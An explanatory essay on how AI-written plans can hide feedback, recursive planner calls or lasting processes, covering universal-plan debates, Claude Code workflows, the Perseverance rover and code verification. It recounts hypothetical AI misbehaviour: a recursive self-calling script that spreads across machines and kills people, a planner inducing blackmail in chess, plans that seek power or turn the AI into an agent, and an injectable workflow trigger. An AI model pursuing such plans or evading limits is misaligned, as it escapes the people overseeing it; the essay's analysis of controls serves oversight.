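A complete plan for a game of chess is too large to write down. If the opponent has about 30 legal replies at every turn, a plan for one player's first ten moves needs about 20 trillion entries. A commenter on the post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* says a planner would probably hand over a three-step plan instead: move the queen's pawn, look at the board, then ask for another plan. An executor that follows it plays as well as the planner can.

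The post, which reconstructs a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that most plans able to achieve something difficult involve gaining power, whoever carries them out. The commenter applied this to chess. A planner looking for the plan most likely to win might have the player ask the grandmaster about a recent trip to Madrid, and then call the planner again. The question looks polite in the written plan, but it makes the grandmaster realise that the player knows about an affair, and he loses on purpose.

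Size is only part of the difficulty. Another commenter considers a planner running biology experiments, where a surprising result may require a new theory. To write the whole plan in advance, the planner would have to work out a new theory for every result that might occur, although most of them never will. A call puts off this work until there is one real result to think about. In the commenter's phrase, "Reasoners are a way of compressing plans". (Knowledge-based programs save space in a similar way, but leave the reasoning to the executor.)

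The same commenter lists what can happen when an oracle is given a very hard task. It may find no plan, or run out of time and memory. Or it may return a plan that involves running a reasoner as events happen, or ask for live observations and give one action at a time. In the last two cases, people still depend on a system that chooses actions during the task, and calling it an oracle doesn't make it safer. The commenter allows that some hard tasks might not need such a system. Finding a cure for cancer, for instance, might take only an enormous amount of fast trial and error, which a planner could specify beforehand.

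Other readers weren't sure that even chess needs calls back to the planner. One thought a short set of written instructions might give an amateur better than even odds of beating a particular expert once, by exploiting habits in that expert's play. A casual player disagreed, because good chess depends on calculating ahead and judging positions, which nobody can do quickly from a written list. Readers also discussed whether a perfect chess book could help a beginner defeat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One pointed out that an author who could predict Carlsen perfectly would need only half a page of moves. Such a fixed sequence works because perfect prediction makes observation unnecessary. Against an opponent the planner can't predict, a fixed sequence would soon include an illegal move.

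### The dispute over universal plans

Planning researchers argued about a similar choice in the 1980s. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planner should start from the goal, without assuming a particular starting situation, and specify a suitable reaction to each situation it anticipates. The executor observes the current situation and looks up the reaction. One of his examples was a robot stacking blocks while a baby moves them.

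In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that universal plans would usually be too large to store. He defined a universal plan as a function from every possible situation to a primitive action that the executor can perform at once. This rules out a table entry that tells the executor to think about the situation and decide. He then compared the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could represent them.

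Suppose a plan reads n sensors, each 0 or 1, and only decides whether to act. There are 2ⁿ situations with two choices in each, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ universal plans. With g logic gates, one can build at most 16ᵍ × (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹ different circuits. Different plans need different circuits, so g has to grow almost as fast as 2ⁿ. By this formula, nearly all plans need at least 20 million gates for 30 sensors and at least 15 billion for 40.

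Ginsberg accepted planning for every likely contingency, and even for vaguely likely ones, but argued that something will eventually happen that the table doesn't cover. Designers must then either let the system plan again or accept that its abilities are fixed. He used the baby to show what replanning can add. Once the baby has moved the same block twice, Ginsberg might try carrying both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. The bathroom idea also shows why a reviewer might dislike planner calls, since it would work but hardly anyone would have approved it in advance.

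In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman (1989) replied that the counting argument covers arbitrary functions, while real tasks have structure. The same argument would imply that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Ginsberg had suggested that stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" would be hard for a universal plan, so Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack of labelled blocks. His demonstration used 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and the circuit that chose the actions had 152 gates.

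Blockhead does this without tracking how most of the blocks are arranged. It keeps a few markers on its picture of the scene, including one on the next block to copy and one on a loose block with the same label. If anything is on top of the loose block, Blockhead moves it to the table and checks again. But the 152 gates do not include the visual system, which can find a block with a given label in a single operation. Ginsberg had already objected that a system's sensors can do much of its planning. Chapman also conceded that Pengi, a more ambitious program built on the same principles, could not handle some new kinds of situation.

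In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, Schoppers described universal plans as stored reactions that use more space to save time. He rejected both extremes of this trade-off but favoured using more space. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, Ginsberg (1989) noted that they seemed to agree on a distinction between plans that specify an action in every situation and plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations.

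A later proof explains why neither side could win outright. In *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) show that no method can supply, for every planning problem in a standard formal language, a universal plan that is small, fast and sure to reach the goal whenever it is reachable. (The proof assumes that a set of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse, as most specialists believe.) The problem becomes easy if the plan may be either large or slow. A large plan can be a gigantic table that the executor searches quickly. A small but slow plan can be a program that, at every step, calls a planner from the current situation, performs the first action of the resulting plan and discards the rest.

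Jonsson and colleagues also found that the small solution can loop forever. Suppose the goal is to lock a door, and the room has a lamp that doesn't affect the door. When the lamp is on, the planner returns "switch the lamp off, then lock the door". When it is off, the planner returns "switch the lamp on, then lock the door". Both plans are correct, but if the executor performs only the first step before calling the planner again, it will keep switching the lamp on and off and never lock the door. They avoid this by requiring the planner always to find a shortest plan, which would leave the lamp alone. A language model isn't guaranteed to do so, so a plan that calls one repeatedly needs its own limit on the number of calls, even if every answer is good.

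The dispute suggests that a reviewer ask whether the task has a compact rule. The cold store task does, since plan C covers 600 readings in three lines. No one knows of such a rule for playing chess well, so a planner with limited space will tend to include calls back to the planner in a chess plan.

### A script that calls its own model

A planner might write calls into its plans because it wants to stay involved. The 2022 essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* argues that it needs no such motive. It imagines a very capable text model with no aims of its own and no memory between answers. The model can think for the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time, and has no information about how anyone is running it. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests two online shops. The user asks for a better way, and it returns a short shell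 script with three steps:

- Ask the model to list ideas for getting paperclips.
- For each idea, ask the model for code that carries it out.
- Run that code.

Each query also includes the goal and a note that the model can be called recursively, so the returned code may contain more calls. The user understands the script and decides not to run it.

The essay then imagines what could have happened. The script might have crashed, or ordered a heap of paperclips. As printed, it misspells a variable and would ask for code to carry out an empty suggestion. In the worst case, one of the calls identifies poor coordination among the programs and produces a better version of the script. The programs multiply across the available computers, the best-organised group shuts down the others, and the resulting system kills people in pursuit of paperclips. The model is no smarter at the end than at the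 beginning. When the user tells the model not to call itself, it suggests getting another model and sending that one a similar request.

The first part of the story is convincing. A model trained only to give good answers can recommend a loop of calls because such loops are useful, just as it can recommend a shop. Plans therefore still need rules even when the planner has no hidden goals. The story also shows that a reviewer learns little from reading such a script, because no line gives the actions that will follow, even though every line is easy to understand.

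The catastrophe also requires the model to write code reliable enough that errors don't make the whole structure fail. The executor has to run whatever code comes back, with access to other machines, without anyone limiting the number of calls or stopping the process in time. The last step of the script matters most. If the script printed the ideas and code instead of running the code, the same calls would produce a document for the user to read. A reviewer should therefore check what the executor does with each answer as well as how many times it calls the model.

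### Planner calls in current software

Commercial products now use similar scripts. In May 2026 Anthropic added dynamic workflows to its coding tool Claude Code. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how its Claude model writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents in a single session. Each subagent is a separate run of a model with its own instructions and tools. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) recommends the feature for many kinds of work besides programming.

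The sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* has one subagent list the source files in a folder, starts another subagent for each file to look for missing authentication checks, and collects the answers. Claude sets the order of the work when it writes the script, instead of deciding turn by turn what to do next, but each subagent still chooses its own actions. In the terms used here, the script is a sensing loop whose steps are planner calls. Anthropic also suggests open-ended requests, such as fixing errors until a check passes or two rounds bring no progress.

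Other developers have adopted the pattern. Teknium's *Dynamic Workflow* presents a version that comes installed by default with Nous Research's Hermes agent. It moves the plan, the loop and the intermediate results into a script, because an agent that keeps them all in its context eventually runs out of room.

Researchers have used the same idea to handle long or complicated problems. *Interactive and Expressive Code-Augmented Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) let a model write its plan one piece of code at a time, with functions that start a new model session for a subtask, and found these functions crucial for solving its test tasks. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the user's prompt is a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to examine the prompt and can call a function that runs another copy of the whole system on a new prompt. *Recursive Language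 Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that hand a subproblem to a child call, which receives only its own part of the work and returns only the answer. This keeps each call manageable, but a reviewer who reads the parent's record won't see the child's reasoning.

A related technique, described in Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, reduces the number of calls to the planner by having Claude write Python code that uses tools such as a database. To find which of 20 employees have exceeded their budgets, one program makes all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those who have. Without the program, Claude would request one lookup, read the result and request the next. The program can loop and branch on the results without calling Claude again, so a sensing loop replaces a replanning loop for that part of the work.

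The results depended on the task. In a project-management test with 75 tools, the technique cut billed input by about 38% with no loss of accuracy. In customer-service tests where each turn needed only one or two tool calls in sequence, scores stayed the same and costs rose by about 8%. Anthropic advises against the technique where each step depends on Claude's reasoning about the previous result. In those tasks a program must return to the model, as the chess example would suggest.

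Some developers also run loops outside the agent. *The Coming Loop*, a programmer's essay from June 2026, describes systems that take a task from a queue, let an agent attempt it, and then decide whether to send the agent back to work. It quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying "My job is to write loops". Claude Code can also receive its instructions from a scheduled task instead of a person. The essay reports good results when porting code to another programming language, testing ways to make programs faster, and looking for security flaws. It also reports that in code that has to last, each pass tends to add another small safeguard, until the program looks more robust but nobody understands it.

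Anthropic offers dynamic workflows with all its paid subscriptions, though that doesn't show how much people use them. Anyone who accepts AI-written programs as plans should expect some of them to contain calls to a model.

### Four rules for planner calls

The strictest rule is to allow no calls to any model. The plan then contains everything the executor might do, and the planner can't affect the task after handover. The plan still needs an instruction for events it doesn't otherwise cover, such as "sound an alarm and keep the refrigerator shut." Under this rule, the planner can't help when its first attempt was wrong, and that help made a large difference in the robot experiments. The rule suits tasks where stopping early is safe and a bad action would be worse than an unfinished job.

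A second option is to allow calls but restrict the planner's answers to a fixed list. If the compressor fails, the executor could call the planner to choose between moving the vaccines, telephoning the supervisor and doing nothing. The pharmacist can read all three answers in advance but can't see how the model will choose among them. In the chess example, restricting answers to legal moves would exclude the question about Madrid.

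However, limiting each answer doesn't limit the overall strategy. If an executor asks for one legal chess move at a time, the planner still decides how the whole game is played. The reviewer therefore has to consider the worst that any sequence of listed actions could do. In chess, the worst outcome is a lost game, but if the list includes "send £1,000", enough calls could empty an account.

The list also has to specify the permitted answers themselves, not just their format. Claude Code lets a script require that a subagent's answer match a schema, which describes the answer's structure, and the call fails if the answer still doesn't match after five attempts. But the schema in Anthropic's sample script requires only a list of pieces of text, and the script inserts each piece into the next subagent's instructions. An answer in the right format could therefore contain almost anything. To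 enforce a fixed list, the schema would have to name every permitted answer.

A third rule limits the number of calls. This bounds the computation, stops loops like the one with the lamp, and lets a person inspect every answer afterwards. The limit has to include calls in the plans that the planner returns. If each plan may contain ten calls, and each call may return another plan with ten calls, four levels can produce 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 calls. A single limit of ten calls for the whole task prevents this.

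Anthropic caps the number of agents in each workflow run, which limits the cost of a runaway script. It also shows a warning when a run schedules more than 25 agents or is likely to exceed 1.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process), but the run continues. If a user turns on a setting called ultracode, Claude decides for itself when a task needs a workflow, and the warning no longer appears. One request can then lead to several workflows in a row, so the cap on each run doesn't limit the total for the task. No cap of this kind prevents a single call from returning a harmful program.

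Under the fourth rule, the executor stops after a call to the planner until a person approves the new plan. This rule is the closest to Karnofsky's tool, because the planner only advises. It also doesn't restrict what the planner may suggest, so it keeps most of the benefit of replanning. But it only suits tasks that can wait for approval. At three in the morning, the vaccines may be too warm before the pharmacist wakes up. Approval also protects only against dangers the person can recognise, and most reviewers would approve the question about Madrid.

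The timing of the approval also matters. Under its manual settings, Claude Code asks for approval before every workflow run, shows the planned phases and lets the user open the script. In automatic mode it asks only before the first run, and in another mode it doesn't ask at all. Even a careful user approves the script before its subagents have produced anything. Claude Code applies the user's permission rules to the subagents' actions, but approving the script doesn't approve those actions. To satisfy the fourth rule, the person would have to see each answer before the executor acts on it.

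| Rule | What the reviewer knows at handover | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | Every possible action | The plan doesn't cover what happens |
| Answers from a fixed list | Every possible action, but not how the model will choose | A harmful sequence of permitted actions |
| Limited number of calls | The most calls that can occur | One harmful answer |
| Approval of each new plan | That a person will see each new plan first | Delay, or a danger the person misses |

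The rules can be combined. For the cold store, the planner might hand over plan C with at most two calls a night and the same three possible answers to each. There are only 3 × 3 = 9 ways to answer both calls. For any other action, the executor would have to telephone the pharmacist.

A rule also has to specify what can trigger a call. Typing "ultracode" in a request tells Claude Code to write a workflow. In earlier versions, the word also worked when another system passed a comment on proposed code into the conversation, so an outsider might have started a workflow by including the word in a comment. Anthropic has since restricted the trigger to text that the user types. A plan that calls the planner whenever "anything unexpected" happens has a similar weakness, because an outsider could trigger a call by causing something unexpected.

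### Separating the planner from the evaluators

In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler allows plans to be revised but does not let the planner decide whether to revise them. Several AI models propose different plans. Separate evaluators compare the plans and help people choose one. Other systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget. Independent monitors follow the results and guide any revision.

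If the cold store worked this way, a monitor would report a dead compressor, several models would suggest responses, and evaluators that wrote none of them would assess each one. The executor wouldn't call the planner. An evaluator that can only accept or reject a response can make a bad choice but can't introduce an action of its own, so its part is much easier to limit than the planner's. A planner trying to get a harmful plan carried out would also have to get it past systems that don't share its aims.

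This protection depends on the evaluators being independent. Drexler stresses that he is describing roles, and that large and arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of them. If copies of one model both write and judge the plans, they may share blind spots or favour the same harmful plan. Using models from different developers would probably help, though models trained on similar data can make similar mistakes.

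Readers disagreed about how much human control would remain. One worried that waiting for people's decisions would make the system too slow to compete with a hostile AI, or too expensive to be useful. Another replied that models could do the evaluating, so the system could respond in real time, using perhaps ten to twenty times the computing power of a single model. The first reader had assumed that people would approve each decision, and withdrew the objection about speed. But using models as evaluators removes the human approval that makes the design attractive to a cautious reviewer. The first reader also argued that a group of mostly well-behaved systems could still drift towards bad outcomes, for example if each part of the organisation pressed for a larger budget.

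Drexler intends the model for long projects that combine many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Such projects usually leave time for people to review a revised plan. For driving a car or playing a board game, which require fast decisions, he thinks a single agent may be efficient and cause no problems.

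## Feedback hidden inside single steps

A plan with no branch points and no planner calls can still respond to events, because one of its steps may contain a controller, such as the thermostat in plan E for the cold store.

Whether plan E is a fixed sequence depends on which actions count as primitives. If they are "install a thermostat" and "switch it on", the plan passes the earlier test, because the executor does the same two things whatever it observes. If they are "compressor on" and "compressor off", the plan fails, because at 3 a.m. the compressor may be running on a warm night and idle on a cold one.

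More generally, we can treat each primitive as a small policy over finer actions. A list of primitives is always a fixed sequence of primitives. It is also a fixed sequence of finer actions if each primitive produces the same finer actions and takes the same time, whatever happens. Time matters because a slow step delays every later one. For example, under "drive to the rock, then drill", the robot starts drilling when it arrives, however long the drive took.

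The same method can hide any amount of feedback. Plan C would become a one-step plan if somebody defined "keep the store between 4 and 6 °C" as a primitive, and any other program could be turned into a single step in the same way. So a rule that allows only fixed sequences does not exclude any program unless it also lists the allowed primitives.

There is no obvious bottom level at which to write that list. Even plan A's "run the compressor" may involve feedback, since many compressors have a switch that cuts the power if the motor overheats. A level is workable if a reviewer can put limits on everything a step might do. That is fairly easy for a robot driving to a point, harder for a step that sets up something permanent, and hardest when a person carries out the step.

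### Driving between waypoints on Mars

Claude generated the waypoints for the Perseverance rover's drives in December 2025, and these drives show how much can happen inside a primitive. JPL defines a waypoint as a fixed location where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, and human planners usually space waypoints no more than 100 metres apart. According to Anthropic, Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in a programming language made for Mars rovers. A signal takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer the rover as it drove.

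The waypoints form a fixed sequence, but the rover chooses its path between them as it drives. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) describes how the rover's AutoNav system photographs the ground while moving, builds a three-dimensional map of hazards and plots a course to the next waypoint. AutoNav processes 600,000 measurement points with every look, and the rover has used it for more than 90% of its total distance. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, an animation of the 10 December drive, shows the paths the rover was evaluating from moment to moment.

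Suppose, to simplify, that the rover could bear left, go straight or bear right once per metre. That 246-metre drive would then allow 3²⁴⁶ paths, or about 10¹¹⁷, although the list of waypoints has only one run. The rover actually stayed very close to the planned route.

The engineers could limit the rover's path without predicting it. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows the drive on an orbital image with several pale green boxes, called "keep-in zones". The self-driving software may only choose routes inside them. The image also shows that human drivers set the first stretch, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

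A zone limits where the rover can go, but people still have to trust the software to avoid hazards inside it. Those hazards can be serious. The Spirit rover drove into a sand trap on Mars in 2009 and never got out. The best evidence about AutoNav is its record, which can't be learned from reading the waypoints. By October 2026, Perseverance had driven 45 kilometres.

*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) describes a general form of this arrangement. A planner has a library of smaller plans, each with a contract that gives its preconditions and effects. The planner can work with the contracts and ignore what happens inside the plans. Agre and Chapman doubted that this would work in complicated settings, because it is very hard to write a smaller plan that fulfils its contract in all circumstances.

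A primitive can also change while the text of the plan stays the same. A member of the rover's operations team says the rover's newest software makes it steer less and check its position against orbital maps during a drive. The same waypoints might therefore produce a different path than they did with the old software. Someone who approves "drive to this point" is approving it for a particular software version and should record which one.

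Timing can vary as well as the path, because the rover's onboard planner reschedules activities during the day (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026). A list of activities for Perseverance therefore doesn't fix exactly where or when the rover will drive.

Planners can use the same kind of primitive in a replanning loop. In *WayFinder* (2026), a robot navigates by itself until it gets stuck, then calls a language model that has the full map and the robot's past path. The model must reply with a reason and the coordinates of one safe point that the robot hasn't tried. The robot's own controller then takes over again. The model decides where the robot goes next but can't tell it how to move. On Mars, Claude made all such decisions before the drive, so the engineers could check the whole route.

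### Steps that leave something running

A drive ends when the rover reaches the waypoint, but plan E's thermostat keeps switching the compressor on and off after 06:00. Installing software, scheduling a job or founding an organisation can also leave something acting after a plan's last step. The earlier check, deleting the planner to see whether the plan still runs, doesn't detect this. A second check is to stop the executor after its last step and see what is still acting. Doing this for plans A and E turns up only plan E's thermostat.

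The process a step leaves running can be very simple. A scheduled job that sends the same report every Monday may never end, but it uses no feedback. A thermostat responds only to temperature. Software can do anything from sending that report to running the planner itself.

An organisation is at least as open-ended. The plan "register a company, transfer £50,000 to it and appoint a director" has three steps and no branch points, but the director can then hire staff, borrow money and make plans that nobody has reviewed. This is a replanning loop with the director in the planner's place.

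Even a simple process can be dangerous. Readers of *Tools want to become agents*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, discussed whether high-frequency trading programs count as agents. One reader thought such a program was no more agent-like than a shotgun rigged to fire when somebody opens a door. That seems right, but the shotgun can kill with only one sensor and one action. A reviewer learns more by asking what a process can affect, when it ends and who can stop it than by asking whether it is an agent.

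Telling the planner to stop doesn't solve the problem. One reader argued that an AI told to do some finite task "and stop" would not create another agent to continue the task, because that would disobey the instruction. The reply was that an AI can suggest a plan and stop, and the plan can still turn it into an agent. In the cold store, the planner stopped as soon as it had written plan E, but this did not require the thermostat to stop.

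A rule can instead require every step that starts something to specify when that thing will end and who can end it sooner. Plan E would then need a line such as "switch the thermostat off at 06:00, or earlier if the pharmacist asks". This works well for devices and scheduled jobs, but less well for a company, which may have employees and debts by the time anybody wants to close it.

The origin of the controller matters too. A reviewer can look up the history of a thermostat from an established manufacturer. But if the step is "install the attached program" and the planner wrote the program, the planner's choices still determine what happens, as in plan C. The reviewer should then treat the program as part of the plan and apply the same limits to its branches, loops and planner calls.

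### Instructions for people

Agre and Chapman tested a plan for people to carry out. Agre's flat in Boston was about three blocks from a subway station, along a route that is hard to describe without a map. They gave three people who didn't know the area one sentence of directions: out of the door and left, to the end of the street, across Essex Street, left up the hill, then the first right. All three found the station.

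The directions are written as a fixed sequence, but they work only because the walker keeps looking around. Essex Street has no sign near the crossing. Reaching the hill requires a short detour around a fence, and a parking lot comes just before the "first right". The directions also rely on the walker to disobey them when necessary, for example if the street is full of slush or dangerous-looking people.

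Agre and Chapman use the example to contrast two views of plans. In the first, a plan is a program written by a smart planner. The executor performs each step mechanically and returns control to the planner if it runs into trouble. In the second, a plan is a communication, which the executor uses along with everything else it knows as it keeps reconsidering what to do.

They saw the second kind of plan use in videotapes of people playing arcade games together. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other might wait for a doorway, first turn right to kill a monster, or fetch an energy pod and come back. Sometimes there was no left turn but an obvious right one, and the player turned right without comment. The players generally treated all of these as following the instruction.

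The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had reached a similar view while studying how people used a photocopier with a computerised help system. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with two kinds of navigator. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, a group of Pacific islands, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves, stars and clouds. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe the course. Suchman argued that all action is more like the Trukese way of sailing, however carefully people plan it. Written as a plan, "sail to that island" is a fixed sequence with one step, even though the navigator relies on feedback throughout that step.

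Suchman compares a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the detail because the traveller can also look at the ground. This is a problem for a reviewer, because much of what determines the traveller's route is not on the map.

Writing longer instructions does not remove the need for judgement. Suchman describes an exercise in which the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had students write down a short conversation and, beside it, everything the speakers had understood. When he demanded a complete account that relied on no shared background, the students gave up because each explanation needed its own explanation. Suchman (1983) had already considered office procedures impossible to complete in the same way.

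Vera and Simon didn't accept the wider theory. In *Situated Action*, they defended the idea that intelligence works by manipulating symbols, and held that symbolic systems can perform such tasks too. A reviewer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a person's judgement takes place in the executor rather than in the text of the plan, whether or not it is a computation.

This judgement can protect against a bad plan. A pharmacist told to throw away every vaccine in the store will probably ask why, whereas a program would just do it. But people can also be too willing to make sense of what they are told. In another of Garfinkel's experiments, students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about their personal problems and got random answers. They took the answers as considered advice, and explained contradictions as a change of mind or a sign of some deeper purpose. A person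 carrying out an AI's plan might similarly invent a good reason for a step that has none.

People may also add planner calls. The Boston directions don't mention what to do if you get lost, because anyone would know to ask for new directions. If the directions came from an AI on the walker's phone, the walker would probably ask the AI. A rule against planner calls therefore has to cover both what is in the plan and what people do while carrying it out.

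### The objection that danger lies in the search

A careful reviewer could find the hidden feedback described so far. Armstrong's essay gives a reason to expect planners to include such feedback. Suppose an AI has to find the best plan for some goal, using only the resources of the people who run it. The AI itself is one of those resources, and may be the most effective one. For almost any goal, the best plan is then to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

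Such a plan needn't be described that way. Armstrong suggests that it could be a complicated plan with this side effect, or could copy the AI's software into an agent. It could also have people consult the AI often and follow its advice. A list of permitted primitives without "install software" blocks the direct way of copying the AI, but does little about frequent consultation, because people would choose to do that themselves.

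Armstrong's argument only requires the AI to search for the best plan among options that include plans of this kind. He describes the AI as "motivated" to bring this about, but it doesn't need a motive. The paperclip script that calls its own model illustrates the same point. One reader objected that Google Maps doesn't direct people to Timbuktu when they want to go to Tunbridge Wells. Google Maps only searches through routes, so it also can't recommend that they make it their chauffeur.

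It therefore matters whether a list of primitives limits the planner's search or only filters its results. If the planner considers only combinations of steps on the list, it never ranks the plan that makes it an agent. If it considers all plans and a reviewer rejects those with forbidden steps, the planner may look for a way to get the same result with permitted steps. It is easy to limit a route finder's search. With a language model, it is much easier to restrict the form of the answer than what the model considers while producing it.

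John Wentworth's broader argument applies even if the AI has no part in carrying out the plan. Raemon paraphrases it in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, imagining a list of every possible plan for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. Nearly all of them fail, and most of the ones that work involve acquiring resources and power. It takes little information to specify a plan that seeks power, but a great deal to specify human values, so most ways of seeking power are bad for people. On this view, the hard part is finding a good plan, whoever carries it out.

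Raemon considers the obvious response of having a reviewer inspect the plans and reject the bad ones. The reviewer might not be able to tell which are bad, and might have to read a great many. If the planner offered working plans at random and one in a million were acceptable, the reviewer would read about a million on average to find an acceptable one. Training the planner to offer only plans that seem reasonable might teach it to make plans look reasonable whether or not they are.

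This argument applies to fixed sequences as much as to policies, so limiting the form of plans doesn't answer it. But real planners don't choose at random among the plans that would work. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to propose the kinds of plan that people propose, most of which don't involve taking over anything. The argument is stronger for tasks that no human plan has achieved, because imitation helps less with those.

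The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to the post by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, including beating a chess grandmaster, proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters without seeking power. Ngo guessed that it also fails for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. The post therefore still has to explain why curing cancer is more like taking over the galaxy than like playing chess.

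One reader thought that a safe system could do a task if the task was easy enough, or isolated enough from the real world. Ngo asked why the danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and nobody had a precise answer. Another reader pointed out that an arbitrarily powerful system might drug the grandmaster to be sure of winning. Ngo replied that everyone agreed about such systems, and that what mattered was whether some AI that people could build would do the task safely.

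The most useful reply for choosing primitives was that chess programs behave well because people can fully describe the moves they search through. The reader added that someone who had to win at chess by any means would get a copy of Stockfish, a strong chess program, rather than study the game. A complete list of primitives works for chess because legal moves are enough to win. Nobody can write such a list for curing cancer, because it would have to include running experiments, buying equipment and persuading people to join trials, each of which could involve almost any action.

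The post was trying to explain conversations from late 2021 in which Ngo had made a related suggestion to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Ngo thought it might be possible to build general AI systems that only state plans for a goal people specify, without executing them. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, did not think this was a significant improvement if the plans were meant to be powerful enough to save the world once people carried them out. He thought an AI whose plans were too weak to do much harm would be safe but practically useless.

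Yudkowsky also described a powerful plan in which megabytes of instructions direct tiny manipulators to put trillions of atoms in place. No human could check what all the instructions were for. Such a plan could be a fixed sequence of the simplest possible primitives, with no controller hidden in any of them, so every rule about form would allow it.

Another participant thought that separating planning from execution still helps. A plan that people carry out can cause a disaster only if it is too complicated for them to realise where it is leading, so a system that only states plans would need to be more intelligent to cause a disaster than one that acts directly. This is a reason to prefer plans that people can understand, and they couldn't understand a megabyte of instructions for moving atoms, whatever its form. How much safety this adds depends on whether understandable plans are good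 enough for the task, and Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about tasks of that kind.

### Writing a list of permitted steps

A list of permitted primitives is more useful if each entry includes limits as well as a name. The table lists suggested limits for the examples above.

| Step | Does it react to events? | When does it end? | Limits to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the compressor for 15 minutes | Hardly | After 15 minutes | None beyond the time |
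| Drive to this point | Yes | On arrival, if it arrives | Permitted area, time limit, software version |
| Install a thermostat | Yes | Not by itself | Temperature range, end time, who can switch it off |
| Install a program that the planner wrote | Depends on the program | Depends on the program | The program's text, which the reviewer treats as part of the plan |
| Found a company | Yes, and it can make new plans | Perhaps never | Probably best to leave it off the list |
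| Ask the pharmacist to deal with it | Yes | When the pharmacist decides | What the pharmacist may spend or change, and whether to consult the planner |

A reviewer can use such a list to tell whether a plan could install software, spend money or leave something running, and to see the most each step could do. Someone has to write the list and get the limits right before software can enforce it.

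Smaller primitives don't always make a plan safer. A planner could replace "drive to this point" with thousands of wheel movements, all visible in the plan. But the rover would then have no way to avoid a rock that the orbital images didn't show, and a reviewer would find the wheel movements much harder to judge than a line on a map. Similarly, banning thermostats would leave the pharmacy with plan A, which would let the vaccines get warm.

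A reviewer can also learn little from the list about how steps combine. A permitted drive can end somewhere that makes the next one dangerous, even if each is safe from other starting points. To find such problems, a reviewer has to consider the whole plan, for example by simulating it, as JPL did with the rover.

Steps that send messages are the hardest to limit. Most plans for an organisation will need a step like "Send an email to the supplier", which ends at once and looks harmless. But the email might ask the supplier to install a program, hire someone or call the planner, and the supplier is not bound by the list. The reviewer can require the planner to include the exact words of every message, which makes the request visible but doesn't show what the supplier will do after reading it.

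## Enforcing the chosen form on generated code

Limits on loops, primitives and planner calls have no effect unless something stops the plans that break them. A person can check a ten-line plan by reading it, but may miss problems in a longer program. Song and colleagues warn that model-written robot code can contain invalid operations and unsafe sequences of actions. Software can do most of the checking, provided the planner can't change that software.

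### Six checks, in order

1. Have the planner write in a small language that offers only assignments, "if" statements, counted loops and calls to named primitives.
2. Parse the plan, which means converting its text into a tree of instructions, and reject it if the tree contains anything outside the language.
3. Require a fixed maximum for every loop, including retries.
4. Compare the plan with two lists: the sensors that a branch may read, and the primitives that a step may use, with their limits.
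5. Trace which data can influence which action.
6. Run the plan in an interpreter that offers only the listed sensors and primitives.

The second check should work from a list of permitted constructs, because a list of forbidden ones lets through anything its author forgot. The sixth check limits the harm when earlier checks miss something. If they overlook a call that installs software, for example, the call fails because the interpreter has no such function.

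Linux has long applied similar checks to small programs that people load into its kernel. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) applies such checks to programs that a language model writes.

### How Linux checks a program before running it

Linux lets people add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system called eBPF, for example to filter network traffic. A mistake in the kernel can crash the whole computer, so a component called the verifier checks each program before it runs. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the verifier rejects programs that might run forever, read memory they are not allowed to, or lock up the kernel. Programs that pass do not need checks that would slow them down as they run.

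The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* describes two stages. The first examines how the instructions connect and rejects any that are unreachable. The second follows every possible path from the first instruction and records the possible values of each variable. If a variable is between 10 and 30 and the program tests whether it is above 20, the verifier follows one path where it is 10 to 20 and another where it is 21 to 30. If a later instruction tests whether the same variable is above 40, the verifier can rule that out on both paths.

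Before Linux 5.3, the eBPF verifier rejected every loop, so programmers often had to write out each repetition. It now accepts a loop if it can show that the loop ends, which it does by following every pass. eBPF Docs estimate that 100 passes over 20 instructions, with a few branches, use several thousand of the million instructions that the verifier will examine. Most users without administrator rights are still limited to 4,096 instructions per program, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023).

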